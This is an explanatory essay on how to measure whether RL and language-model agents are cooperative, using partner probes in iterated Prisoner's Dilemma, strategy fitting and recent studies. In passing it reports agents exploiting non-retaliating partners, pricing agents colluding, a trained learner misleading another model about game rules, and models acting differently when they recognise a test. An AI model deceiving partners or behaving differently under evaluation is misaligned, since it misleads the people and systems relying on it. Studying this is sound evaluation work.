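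The base-chance result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Most scenarios make few of the seven demands, so the base chance $\rho$ appears several times in most expected scores. An entry that scores well across scenarios therefore tends to get a high base chance, whatever the reason for its success. Small differences in $\rho$ also have large effects on expected scores. One of Team 2's entries had a base chance of 0.85 and one of Team 10's had 0.76, which gives expected scores of 0.33 and 0.15 in a scenario without demands.

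The "abilities" have a related problem, because the model infers them from the tested agents' own rewards. In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish visitors earned more than prosocial ones among bots that retaliate. If a scenario like that had the reciprocity label, the model would assign the selfish visitors a higher reciprocity ability. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that some demands occur in only a few scenarios. They interpreted ability profiles only for entries whose scores the model predicted reasonably well.

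According to the contest report, as cited by Tešić and colleagues, the winner used a hand-written policy tailored to each game. This is more direct evidence that a high score didn't require learning to cooperate. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the rewards of the top 12 teams' agents with those of the bots around them, and argues that the tested agents' average reward is not enough to measure cooperative intelligence.

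A similar contest now exists for language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) adapts Melting Pot's approach to Concordia, a simulation in which agents interact in ordinary language. The evaluation places language-model agents in unfamiliar mixed-motive situations and aims to measure how well they find and use opportunities for mutual gain. A score based only on the tested agents' rewards couldn't separate that skill from exploitation, since both can raise those rewards.

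## How can one tell conditional, conventional and indiscriminate cooperation apart?

An average score in a mixed group doesn't show how an agent treats any one kind of partner. Researchers can find out by freezing the agent's policy and pairing it with partners they have chosen for the purpose. Eight such tests, or probes, cover most of the failures in the earlier experiments:

- A copy of the agent shows whether it can cooperate at all, but not how it treats strangers or defectors.
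- A cooperator from another training run shows whether the agent relies on a private convention. If the pair fails, either agent's convention could be the cause, so the test needs several such partners.
- An always-cooperate partner shows whether the agent exploits those who never retaliate. Some agents do this and still reciprocate with partners that can punish them.
- An always-defect partner shows how much the agent loses to someone it can't influence. It misses more selective weaknesses, as it did with the POLA agents in the Coin Game.
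- A tit-for-tat partner shows whether the agent can get along with someone who is willing to cooperate but retaliates. Indiscriminate cooperators pass this test too.
- A single defection followed by cooperation shows whether the agent retaliates and whether it then forgives. The answer can depend on when the defection comes.
- A mid-game switch shows how the agent handles a lasting change. Switching only from cooperation to defection doesn't show whether the agent would ever resume cooperating.
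- A trained best response can find weaknesses that the researchers didn't think of, but a failed search doesn't prove that there are none.

### The probes in a ten-round game

The table shows the results of applying the probes to four policies in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Always-cooperate is the indiscriminate cooperator and tit-for-tat is the conditional one. The two conventional cooperators are the defection-signal agent, which opens with a defection, and the cooperation-signal agent, which opens with a cooperation. After the first round, each cooperates only with partners that made the same opening move as it did. Grim trigger stands in for the cooperator from another run. The tested agent's score is listed first.

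| Partner | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Defection-signal agent | Cooperation-signal agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | 30 to 30 | 30 to 30 | 28 to 28 | 30 to 30 |
| Cooperator from another run | 30 to 30 | 30 to 30 | 14 to 9 | 30 to 30 |
| Always-cooperate | 30 to 30 | 30 to 30 | 50 to 0 | 30 to 30 |
| Always-defect | 0 to 50 | 9 to 14 | 1 to 46 | 9 to 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 to 30 | 30 to 30 | 14 to 9 | 30 to 30 |
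| Defects only in round 5 | 27 to 32 | 29 to 29 | 46 to 1 | 27 to 32 |
| Cooperates for five rounds, then defects | 15 to 40 | 19 to 24 | 30 to 5 | 15 to 40 |
| Defects for five rounds, then cooperates | 15 to 40 | 21 to 21 | 16 to 36 | 29 to 9 |
| Best response | 0 to 50 | 27 to 32 | 1 to 46 | 3 to 48 |

The defection-signal agent defects against tit-for-tat and cooperates with a constant defector, but self-play reveals neither fault. Its 14 to 9 score against tit-for-tat would count as a win in a contest, although each player could have scored 30.

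The cooperation-signal agent is harder to detect. It matches tit-for-tat on the first five probes, including the one with a constant defector. But if its partner cooperates in the first round, it cooperates in every later round, so a partner can cooperate once and then defect nine times for 48 points. A probe that defects in round 5 reveals the difference, because tit-for-tat would retaliate and this agent keeps cooperating.

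Timing also matters for the other signal. If a partner defects only in round 1, the defection-signal agent cooperates from round 2 on and both players score 28. Tit-for-tat and the same partner score 29 each. An experimenter looking only at the scores could easily mistake the defection-signal agent for a forgiving one, so it is safer to try the defection in several rounds.

Only two of these probes give all four policies different scores, and one of them is the partner that defects for five rounds and then cooperates. But grim trigger and the cooperation-signal agent both score 29 to 9 with that partner. The probe with a defection in round 5 separates them, since grim trigger scores 37 to 17 there. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* draws on a collection of 240 strategies for this game, which would supply many more partners, but averaging over all of them would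 hide the differences that make the probes useful.

### Working out a strategy from its moves

Scores discard most of what happens in a game, so a more direct method is to record how often the agent cooperates after each joint outcome of the previous round. The table gives these rates for four simple rules. One of them, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one.

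| Rule | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two copies of any of these rules play each other without mistakes, their play fills in only the first column, where all four rules have the same entry.

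To use response rates, one must also assume that only the last round affects an agent's choice. This is false for the defection-signal agent, which cooperates with its copy after a mutual defection in round 1 but defects against tit-for-tat after a mutual defection in round 2. Its rates would therefore change with its partner, even though its policy stays the same.

A finite automaton can represent such an agent. It has a few internal states, each with a move attached, and the partner's last move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states. The defection-signal agent needs three, one for the opening, one in which it cooperates for good and one in which it defects for good. Researchers compare the recorded moves with the moves various automata would have made and choose the closest match.

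Real players make mistakes, so the comparison has to allow for error. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) estimates how common six strategies are among people with a method that does this. In its simplest form, if $m_k$ of a player's $n$ moves match strategy $k$ and each move goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the likelihood of the player's moves under that strategy is

$$L_k = (1-\varepsilon)^{m_k}\,\varepsilon^{\,n-m_k}$$

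If an agent and its partner both cooperate in all ten rounds, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger have the same likelihood, and more games of this kind wouldn't help tell them apart. If the partner defects only in round 5 and the agent still cooperates throughout, always-cooperate matches all ten of the agent's moves and tit-for-tat matches all but the sixth. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that one mismatch makes always-cooperate 19 times as likely as tit-for-tat.

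When people could send messages to an AI partner only before play, the method classified 55.6% of them as playing grim trigger. When they could send messages repeatedly, it classified 40.1% as playing always-cooperate. Very cooperative games provide little evidence about which of these two strategies a person is using, so these classifications may be unreliable.

Language models often fit none of the standard rules. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round games against themselves. They compared each agent's moves with four rules (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift). When the match was unclear, they used a neural network trained on simulated play to choose the label. Most games matched no rule exactly. Of the tit-for-tat labels, 94.6% were the network's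 closest match for play that fitted none of the four rules.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) handles doubtful cases by analysing mainly predictions in which its classifier gives one strategy a probability above 0.9. This removes close calls between the four candidate strategies. But because the classifier has only those four options, it can still give a high probability to tit-for-tat, as the nearest match, when the agent is doing something else.

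If a partner defects mostly in games that have already gone badly, an agent's low cooperation after a betrayal may reflect the earlier trouble rather than the betrayal itself. Researchers can separate the two by running the same history twice, once overriding the partner's move with a defection and once without, and comparing what the agent does next. This is easy with a language model because they can give it the same history as often as they like.

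### Generous and extortionate partners

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared two generations of language models using scripted partners. The models played 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma presented as an investment game. Each player got 5 points for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 7 and a lone cooperator 2. The partner was either extortionate or generous, and a generous one always rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. The researchers also varied the partner's stated reputation and its facial expressions, which made 18 conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each played 39 games per condition, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each played 10.

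The newer models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones, so their cooperation was not indiscriminate. The older models cooperated in 74.4% of rounds with generous partners. The paper reports 33.4% for extortionate partners, but it gives the same figure for partners with a bad reputation, and its other averages imply a value between 20% and 28%. Either way, the newer models distinguished more sharply between generous and extortionate partners.

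De Melo and colleagues also fitted finite automata. When the partner's reputation was good or unknown, tit-for-tat fitted the newer models best against extortionate partners, and always-cooperate did against generous partners in all but one case. A single policy could produce both labels, since tit-for-tat and always-cooperate make the same moves with a generous partner.

The fitted automata also missed defection in the last round. GPT-5.2 defected in the last round of all 90 games with generous partners, including those where always-cooperate was the best fit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in that round in all 90 games, and Gemini 3 in 55. One wrong prediction in 20 barely affects the fit, but a partner who relied on the always-cooperate fit would wrongly expect GPT-5.2 to cooperate in the last round.

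As a control, the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned more whatever the partner did. An agent that only imitates its partner would still copy defections and earn less. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and their explanations often mentioned matching the partner. The newer models cooperated in every round at their normal settings, though each played only one game per condition. This is decent evidence that the newer models' reciprocity in the main game was more than imitation.

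The newer models also responded to a partner's reputation, not only to its behaviour. They cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 41.5% of the time with those described as competitive, even though the scripted partners played the same way whatever their reputation. Against a generous partner with a bad reputation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically defected at first but soon switched to cooperation.

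Another weakness of the comparison between generations is that the newer models had to explain every move, while the older models' main games required no explanations. De Melo and colleagues had kept the older models' explained games separate because explaining a choice can change it. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from the instruction to explain.

### An anonymous group

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five small open models in two ways. In the first test, each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four scripted partners, two generous and two extortionate. Jung and colleagues measured how much more the model cooperated with the generous partners than with the extortionate ones, and how much its cooperation dropped after betrayal. The drop is the cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus the rate after the partner alone defected. It is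 0 for always-cooperate and 100 percentage points for both tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so it measures retaliation but not forgiveness.

The second test used groups of five agents running the same model. In each episode every pair played ten rounds, and the agents saw records of earlier episodes without names, so they couldn't recognise a past partner. In some groups, two of the five were told to stay cooperative, retaliate only mildly and forgive. The last column below shows how this changed the cooperation of the other three. All figures are in percentage points.

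| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after betrayal | Change with two instructed cooperators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 53 | 93 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 33 | 47 | 11.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −12 | −28 | −11.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B-it | 7 | 14 | −8.9 |

Qwen3 and DeepSeek retaliated most in the first test. In the second, they cooperated more when some of their partners were reliably cooperative. Both results suggest conditional cooperation. Llama cooperated more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, which is hard to call any kind of reciprocity.

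The group results are less conclusive because they average over all of an agent's partners. When Llama and Gemma cooperated less, they may have been exploiting the instructed cooperators, or they may have become more hostile to everyone. Separate cooperation rates for each type of pairing would distinguish the two. The instructed cooperators didn't cooperate unconditionally. They cooperated less when only two of the five agents had the instruction than when all five did, by 3.5 points for Qwen3 and 23.5 points for Gemma.

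Qwen3's written reasoning suggests why it sometimes defected against generous partners. It treated the partner's chance of cooperating as a fixed number $p$ and compared the expected payoffs of a single round, $3p$ for cooperating and $4p+1$ for defecting. Defecting always wins that comparison. Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen3's cooperation with generous and extortionate partners rose from 53 to 80 points, while Llama's hardly changed. (A summary table in the paper sets the 80 against 29, the average for all three reasoning models, which makes the effect look larger than it was.)

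### Injecting a betrayal

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) forced one agent to defect and then make amends. Two agents running Gemini Pro each chose how much to buy of a good whose price rose with their total purchases. The selfish equilibrium was 5 units each, and the best joint outcome was 3.75 each. The agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by round 5. In round 6 the researchers forced one agent up to 5.625, and the other raised its quantity to 5 in response. They then forced the first agent down to 2.5, and the other returned to 3.75.

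This looks like retaliation followed by forgiveness, but the agent may also have gone back to pursuing its own profit, since 5 is the equilibrium quantity and the most profitable reply to 5.625 would have been about 4.7. Yao and colleagues interpret the move with a formula that has one weight for the other player's payoff and another for punishing inequality. A single quantity can't determine both weights, so they assumed that the weight on the other player's payoff had fallen to zero.

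They show only one run of this test. The cooperative prompt they print, which is for a different game, also tells the agent to punish a partner that exploits it. If the prompt for this game had a similar line, the test mainly showed that the model follows instructions.

Earlier models could be much less forgiving. *When Agents Lie* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Akata and colleagues that GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after one bad interaction, as the grim trigger strategy does. It also cites a 2026 finding by Tewolde and colleagues that models' cooperation in repeated games weakens when their co-players vary.

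### Wording, famous games and small samples

A language model's answer to a probe can depend heavily on details that don't change the game. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told models to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and varied only the layout of that instruction. They ran 30 ten-round games per condition. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the instruction in a bulleted list than in plain prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

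The instruction's layout even reversed the result of a standard probe. Against an always-cooperate partner, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round when the instruction was a table than when it was prose. Cooperating with such a partner earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2 points is the largest difference possible. The model therefore defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the prose.

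Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by the same number, which leaves the game unchanged. Across multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate varied between 27% and 91%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed between 37% and 45%.

Models may also recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma and reproduce what they have read about it. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its larger models almost always cooperated when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even with different payoffs or a neutral story. When the moves were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four models tested mixed them erratically. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) uses colours as labels for this reason.

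Changing a game's labels may not be enough to rule out memorisation, because a model can still recognise the payoffs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) therefore includes a version of each game in which the well-known answer is no longer the best one. In its repeated dilemma, cooperation becomes the better move whatever the partner does. A model that plays this version as it plays the original is probably relying on memory.

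How much history the prompt includes also matters. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a reasoning model plays 30 rounds against fixed opponents but sees only the last ten. If it resumes cooperating 11 rounds after a betrayal, it may have forgiven its partner, or the betrayal may no longer be in the prompt.

Small samples can leave defection undetected. If an agent cooperates in ten games out of ten, its true defection rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. For 39 out of 39, the limit is about 7%. More games with the same prompt don't help with the wording problem. It seems better to spread a fixed number of games over several prompts and report the results for each.

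### Probing a policy and retraining it

All of these probes keep the agent's policy fixed. Some experiments instead fix the partner and let the agent continue training, which tests the learning algorithm. Suppose one selfish learner starts as always-cooperate and another as tit-for-tat, and both train against a partner that always cooperates. Defecting earns a higher reward against this partner, so an effective algorithm should lead both learners to constant defection, and the final result would not show which policy each started with.

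Badjatiya and colleagues' status-quo learners, for example, learned to defect when they trained against a constant cooperator. This shows what the method learns from such a partner, but not how an agent that had already learned to cooperate with its own training partner would treat a constant cooperator if its policy were frozen. The games such an agent plays with the constant cooperator before its first update would show this, so they are worth recording separately.

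Training an opponent against a frozen agent leaves the agent's policy unchanged, so the result still describes that policy. A report that an agent "was trained against a defector" should therefore make clear which player was learning.

This distinction is less clear for language models because they can adapt to the text in their prompt while their weights stay fixed. Adapting within a game is part of the policy being tested, but if the record of one probe stays in the prompt during the next, the second result also depends on the first. De Melo and colleagues cleared the history between games. Jung and colleagues deliberately kept it in their group test, so their later episodes also measure what the agents learned from earlier ones.

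Simulating selection between policies can also give different results from probing them. Han and colleagues simulated a population in which agents tended to copy more successful strategies, and larger payoffs made always-defect more common. But among the language models as a group, play resembling always-defect became less common as payoffs grew. The models' weights were fixed, so the experiment did not remove strategies that earned less.

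## When is it justified to say that an agent is disposed to cooperate?

Probes show what an agent did with selected partners. Calling the agent disposed to cooperate also predicts what it would do with partners and payoffs that nobody has tried. Similarly, a wine glass is fragile even if nothing ever hits it, because it would break if something did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a close link between claims about dispositions and such conditionals. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* gives the simplest version, in which something is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

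When we claim that an agent is disposed to cooperate, the conditions C must include the partner and the payoffs. Tit-for-tat is disposed to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector, so describing it as "disposed to cooperate" is incomplete without specifying the partner.

The simple version also has a problem when testing a disposition changes it. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* discusses dispositions that would vanish as soon as anyone tested them, like the fragility of a glass that a sorcerer would harden the moment something struck it. An agent that is still learning can behave similarly, though more slowly, as when training against an unconditional cooperator teaches it to defect. Whether it was disposed to cooperate with this partner depends on whether we mean its policy before or after that training. We can remove this ambiguity by freezing the policy before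 the test.

### Many policies fit the same games

The ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma shows how little a few games reveal about a policy. A deterministic policy specifies one move for each sequence of moves its partner could have made so far. There is one such sequence before round 1 (the empty one), two before round 2 and 512 before round 10, for a total of 1,023 over the ten rounds. When two copies of a policy cooperate throughout, we see only ten of its 1,023 moves. About $10^{305}$ deterministic policies would have produced the same game.

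A game with a new partner shows at most nine more of the agent's moves, since its opening move is always the same. Seeing all the moves the agent could make takes 512 games, one for each way the partner could play the first nine rounds. That is feasible here, but a 20-round game would require 524,288, and no list of partners could cover a game with free-form messages. Any claim about the agent's disposition in games it has not played therefore relies on an assumption about which policies training tends to produce.

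*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where that assumption failed. An agent was trained to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. A partner that knew the order was sometimes present during training, and the agent learned to follow it. When a new partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could see that it was losing points, and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Both "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow your partner" had earned high rewards in training, and the agent's behaviour fitted the second.

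Shah and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. They contrast this with a loss of competence. For example, the agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down.

An agent that trains only with partners who share could learn to share with everyone, to share only with those who share, or to copy whatever its partner does. Knowing the training reward isn't enough to determine which of these it learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an agent trained to maximise a reward may pursue something that was only correlated with that reward in training. An agent trained on the sum of both players' rewards might therefore have learned a routine that happened to help its partner during training.

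More varied training partners would make such mistakes less likely, but developers have to guess which kinds of variety will matter. Shah and colleagues also caution that they designed many of their examples to show the problem, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it occurs.

### One agent and four views

The language-model agents that Piche and colleagues trained with Advantage Alignment are a good test case because they reciprocate but also exploit unconditional cooperators. The table gives the agents' scores per round in Split No-Comm, where two players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Two greedy players get 82.5 each, and the best joint plan gives about 128 each.

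| Partner | Aligned agent's score | Partner's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of itself | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 |
| Greedy player | 82.0 | 86.5 |

These are averages over eight training runs, and Piche and colleagues report that two of their eight runs turned greedy. Even if two runs in this game scored like the greedy player, which gets 141.7 to a cooperator's 68.3, the other six would have averaged about 131 to the cooperator's 114. Some of the exploitation therefore comes from agents that do reciprocate.

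#### A stable pattern is enough

One could hold that a stable pattern across many partners is all a disposition requires. Nobody needs a theory of glass to find out how easily it breaks. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that we can likewise measure an AI system's dispositions without understanding its inner workings. They describe a disposition as a function

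$$p(v \mid c, \theta)$$

which gives the probability of behaviour $v$ in context $c$ for a system with properties $\theta$. Measuring it means holding the system fixed and varying the context.

On this view, the aligned agent is disposed to cooperate with partners that retaliate and to exploit partners that don't. Whether it counts as cooperative on average depends on how many of each kind of partner the tester includes. Voudouris and colleagues compare such averages to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping in eight indicators, including a piece of chocolate and someone's hand, and counting how many react.

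A better measurement would vary how readily the partner retaliates. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no known last round, suppose the partner always cooperates after the agent cooperates and defects with probability $r$ after the agent defects. As against tit-for-tat, defecting gains 2 points now, but it costs 3 in the next round only if the partner retaliates. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a selfish agent does best by always cooperating when $r$ is at least 0.74. An agent that puts weight $w$ on its partner's reward does best by always cooperating when

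$$\gamma r\,(3-5w) \geq 2-5w$$

The threshold for $r$ falls to 0.56 at $w = 0.2$ and to zero at $w = 0.4$. A tester could look for the value of $r$ at which an agent starts to cooperate, as an engineer looks for the force that breaks a glass.

#### The agent must care about others

A critic could reply that cooperation also requires acting for others' welfare. This motive would matter most when nobody can punish the agent, as in a last round or with a partner too weak to retaliate. The aligned agent looks bad by this standard because it took more from the partner that never retaliated, and because Advantage Alignment uses a partner's interests only as a means to the agent's own reward.

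But the exploitation doesn't prove that the agent gives its partner no weight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent with $w = 0.2$ would still take advantage of partners that seldom retaliate. Generous behaviour is equally ambiguous, since it can come from habit. One could test for habit by changing what the partner gains while keeping the agent's own payoffs the same. In the last round of Trust-and-Split, an agent with the losing hand gives up 1 point for every coin it leaves to its partner, who gains 10. If each coin were worth only half a point to the partner, leaving it would lower the total, so an agent trying to raise total welfare would keep the coins, while one following a habit would still give them away.

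Requiring concern for others also risks confusing cooperation with self-sacrifice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* asks researchers to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism, because developers are unlikely to deploy an agent that anyone can exploit.

#### Reciprocity that pays is only strategy

Others would say that reciprocity is just strategy when it benefits the agent. Even a purely selfish learner cooperates with tit-for-tat if future rewards matter enough, so if such reciprocity counts as a cooperative disposition, almost any competent selfish agent has one. The aligned agent's behaviour supports this objection, because it cooperates less fully when its partner has no way to make cooperation advantageous.

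However, Voudouris and colleagues define propensities as dispositions that vary with incentives, so an agent that responds to incentives may still have a propensity to cooperate. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, note that tit-for-tat's understanding of other players can be implicit, produced by an evolutionary process without reasoning. If we freeze a trained tit-for-tat policy and move it to a game where the future counts for little, it may cooperate just as before, whereas an agent that works out its own advantage would stop. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* similarly distinguishes following a norm to avoid the consequences of breaking it from following it without such calculation. Piche and colleagues didn't change the payoffs in this way after training, so we can't tell which kind of agent they had.

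#### Cooperation belongs to the group

Finally, one could attribute cooperation to an agent and its population together. Lewis observes that when two things are disposed to produce an effect on meeting, we can ascribe the disposition to either one or to the pair. In simple cases the choice makes no difference. But the pricing agents that colluded only with their training partners had adapted to each other, so it would be odd to credit either alone with a disposition to collude. On this view, a pair of aligned agents is fairly cooperative, but a pair made up of an aligned agent and an unconditional cooperator is less so.

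But we can treat the partner as part of the context $c$. "This agent would cooperate with its training partner but not with a stranger" is then a claim about one agent. This is consistent with Voudouris and colleagues' view that a system's disposition can't depend on which other systems an evaluator compares it with. The description works well for frozen policies. When both agents keep learning, each changes the other, and a description of the pair may predict their behaviour better.

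The pattern view is the most useful of the four, as long as any claim that an agent is disposed to cooperate states the conditions under which it holds. Developers usually deploy an agent without its training population, so they need to know how it will behave with the partners it meets. Claims about motive require further tests with changed payoffs. On the present evidence, calling the aligned agent cooperative without qualification would ignore the partners it exploits.

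### Unable or unwilling

An agent can get a low cooperation score because it won't cooperate or because it can't. The Cooperative AI Foundation separates cooperative capabilities, what a system can do, from cooperative propensities, what it tends to do. Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying a task's difficulty to reveal capabilities and its incentives to reveal propensities.

Two agents may both want to share but have learned opposite orders for taking turns. Raising the reward for sharing doesn't help them, but a light showing whose turn it is might. A selfish agent that understands its partner perfectly would ignore the light and share only if the payoffs changed. The coding agents in *CooperBench* (2026) appear to lack the ability to cooperate. They had no obvious reason to work against each other, yet they did much worse together than a single agent given the same total workload.

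Shah and colleagues provisionally propose that a model is capable of a task if a little further tuning makes it do the task well. The rematched pricing agents would pass this test, since they recovered much of their collusion in less than a tenth of the original training time. But further training can also change what an agent is willing to do, so quick recovery doesn't prove that only ability was missing.

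Refusing to cooperate with a defector isn't a failure of either kind. Suppose each agent plays ten rounds with a constant cooperator and ten with a constant defector. Tit-for-tat cooperates in 11 of the 20 rounds, while always-cooperate does so in all 20. Ranking agents by their overall cooperation rate would penalise tit-for-tat for protecting itself.

Inability can also look like cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that language models may cooperate in simple games because they are poor at pursuing goals, which could give false reassurance about more capable agents. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to cut trees that grow back faster when more are standing. At first it was too unskilled to cut many, so cutting better raised its reward whether it was learning to harvest sustainably or as fast as possible. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down the whole forest, and it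 learned restraint only after a long period of almost no reward.

Studying agents' capabilities doesn't show how they will use them. Dafoe and colleagues take agents' preferences as given and focus on capabilities such as understanding others and making credible commitments. They acknowledge that these skills also help with coercion, since a credible commitment can back a threat as well as a promise. They still expect broad gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm, partly because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them. That argument is weaker when one side is more skilled, as when a trained Qwen learner misled GPT-OSS-120B about the rules of Trust-and-Split.

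Greater capability can also make a bad disposition worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that improving a system's model of the world may only help it pursue the wrong goal more competently. For example, an agent that got better at reading its partners could get better at finding those that never retaliate.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) considers both capabilities and cooperative dispositions, such as inequity aversion and greater concern for future rewards. It notes that we can't always adjust agents' objectives, and suggests changing training data or methods to reduce traits such as vengefulness. But desirable traits are hard to list, because a readiness to punish can support cooperation in one setting and start a conflict in another.

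### What a report should specify

Voudouris and colleagues recommend first defining the system, then proposing which features of its situation affect the behaviour, measuring them independently of the system's performance, and recording how the behaviour changes as those features vary. The table applies this method to cooperation, using Piche and colleagues' work as an example.

| What to specify | What the experiments covered |
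| --- | --- |
| System | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct after Advantage Alignment, in eight training runs |
| Partners | Copies, greedy players, cooperators and new learners; the main comparison never paired aligned agents from different runs |
| Incentives | Three games, each with its own payoff rules |
| Horizon | Games of fixed length |
| Learning | The aligned agents' weights stayed fixed during testing |
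| Search for exploits | New learners trained against the aligned agents, with no worst-case guarantee |

Defining the system includes saying whether a claim is about a training method or one trained agent. In Trust-and-Split, the aligned agents averaged 44.9 points to the summed-reward agents' 37.1, which looks like mild exploitation. But the two greedy runs could account for the gap. If they scored 50.6 to 17.5 against these partners, as the selfishly trained agents did, both sides would have averaged about 43 to 44 points in the other six runs, with no exploitation. Results for each run would show whether this happened.

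Game length matters because agents can learn habits that suit only the length of their training games. Shah and colleagues trained one agent in 25-step games where monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step games didn't make this mistake. Piche and colleagues found no difference between training with fixed and with random game lengths, which is somewhat reassuring. Researchers should still report how long the test games were and whether the agents knew when the games would end.

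If an agent will keep learning after deployment, evaluators should test it again after further training with the partners it is likely to meet. For language models, they should also report the prompts and answer formats. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and whether they recognise one is hard to vary because every experiment is a test.

Failing to find an exploit means little without knowing how thorough the search was. A report should describe the type of opponent used in the search, how long it trained, how many runs it had, whether it could see the agent's policy, and how much the opponent gained and the agent lost in the best attempt. It should also include whether the same search succeeded against an agent with a known weakness, because a search that never finds an exploit may be too weak.
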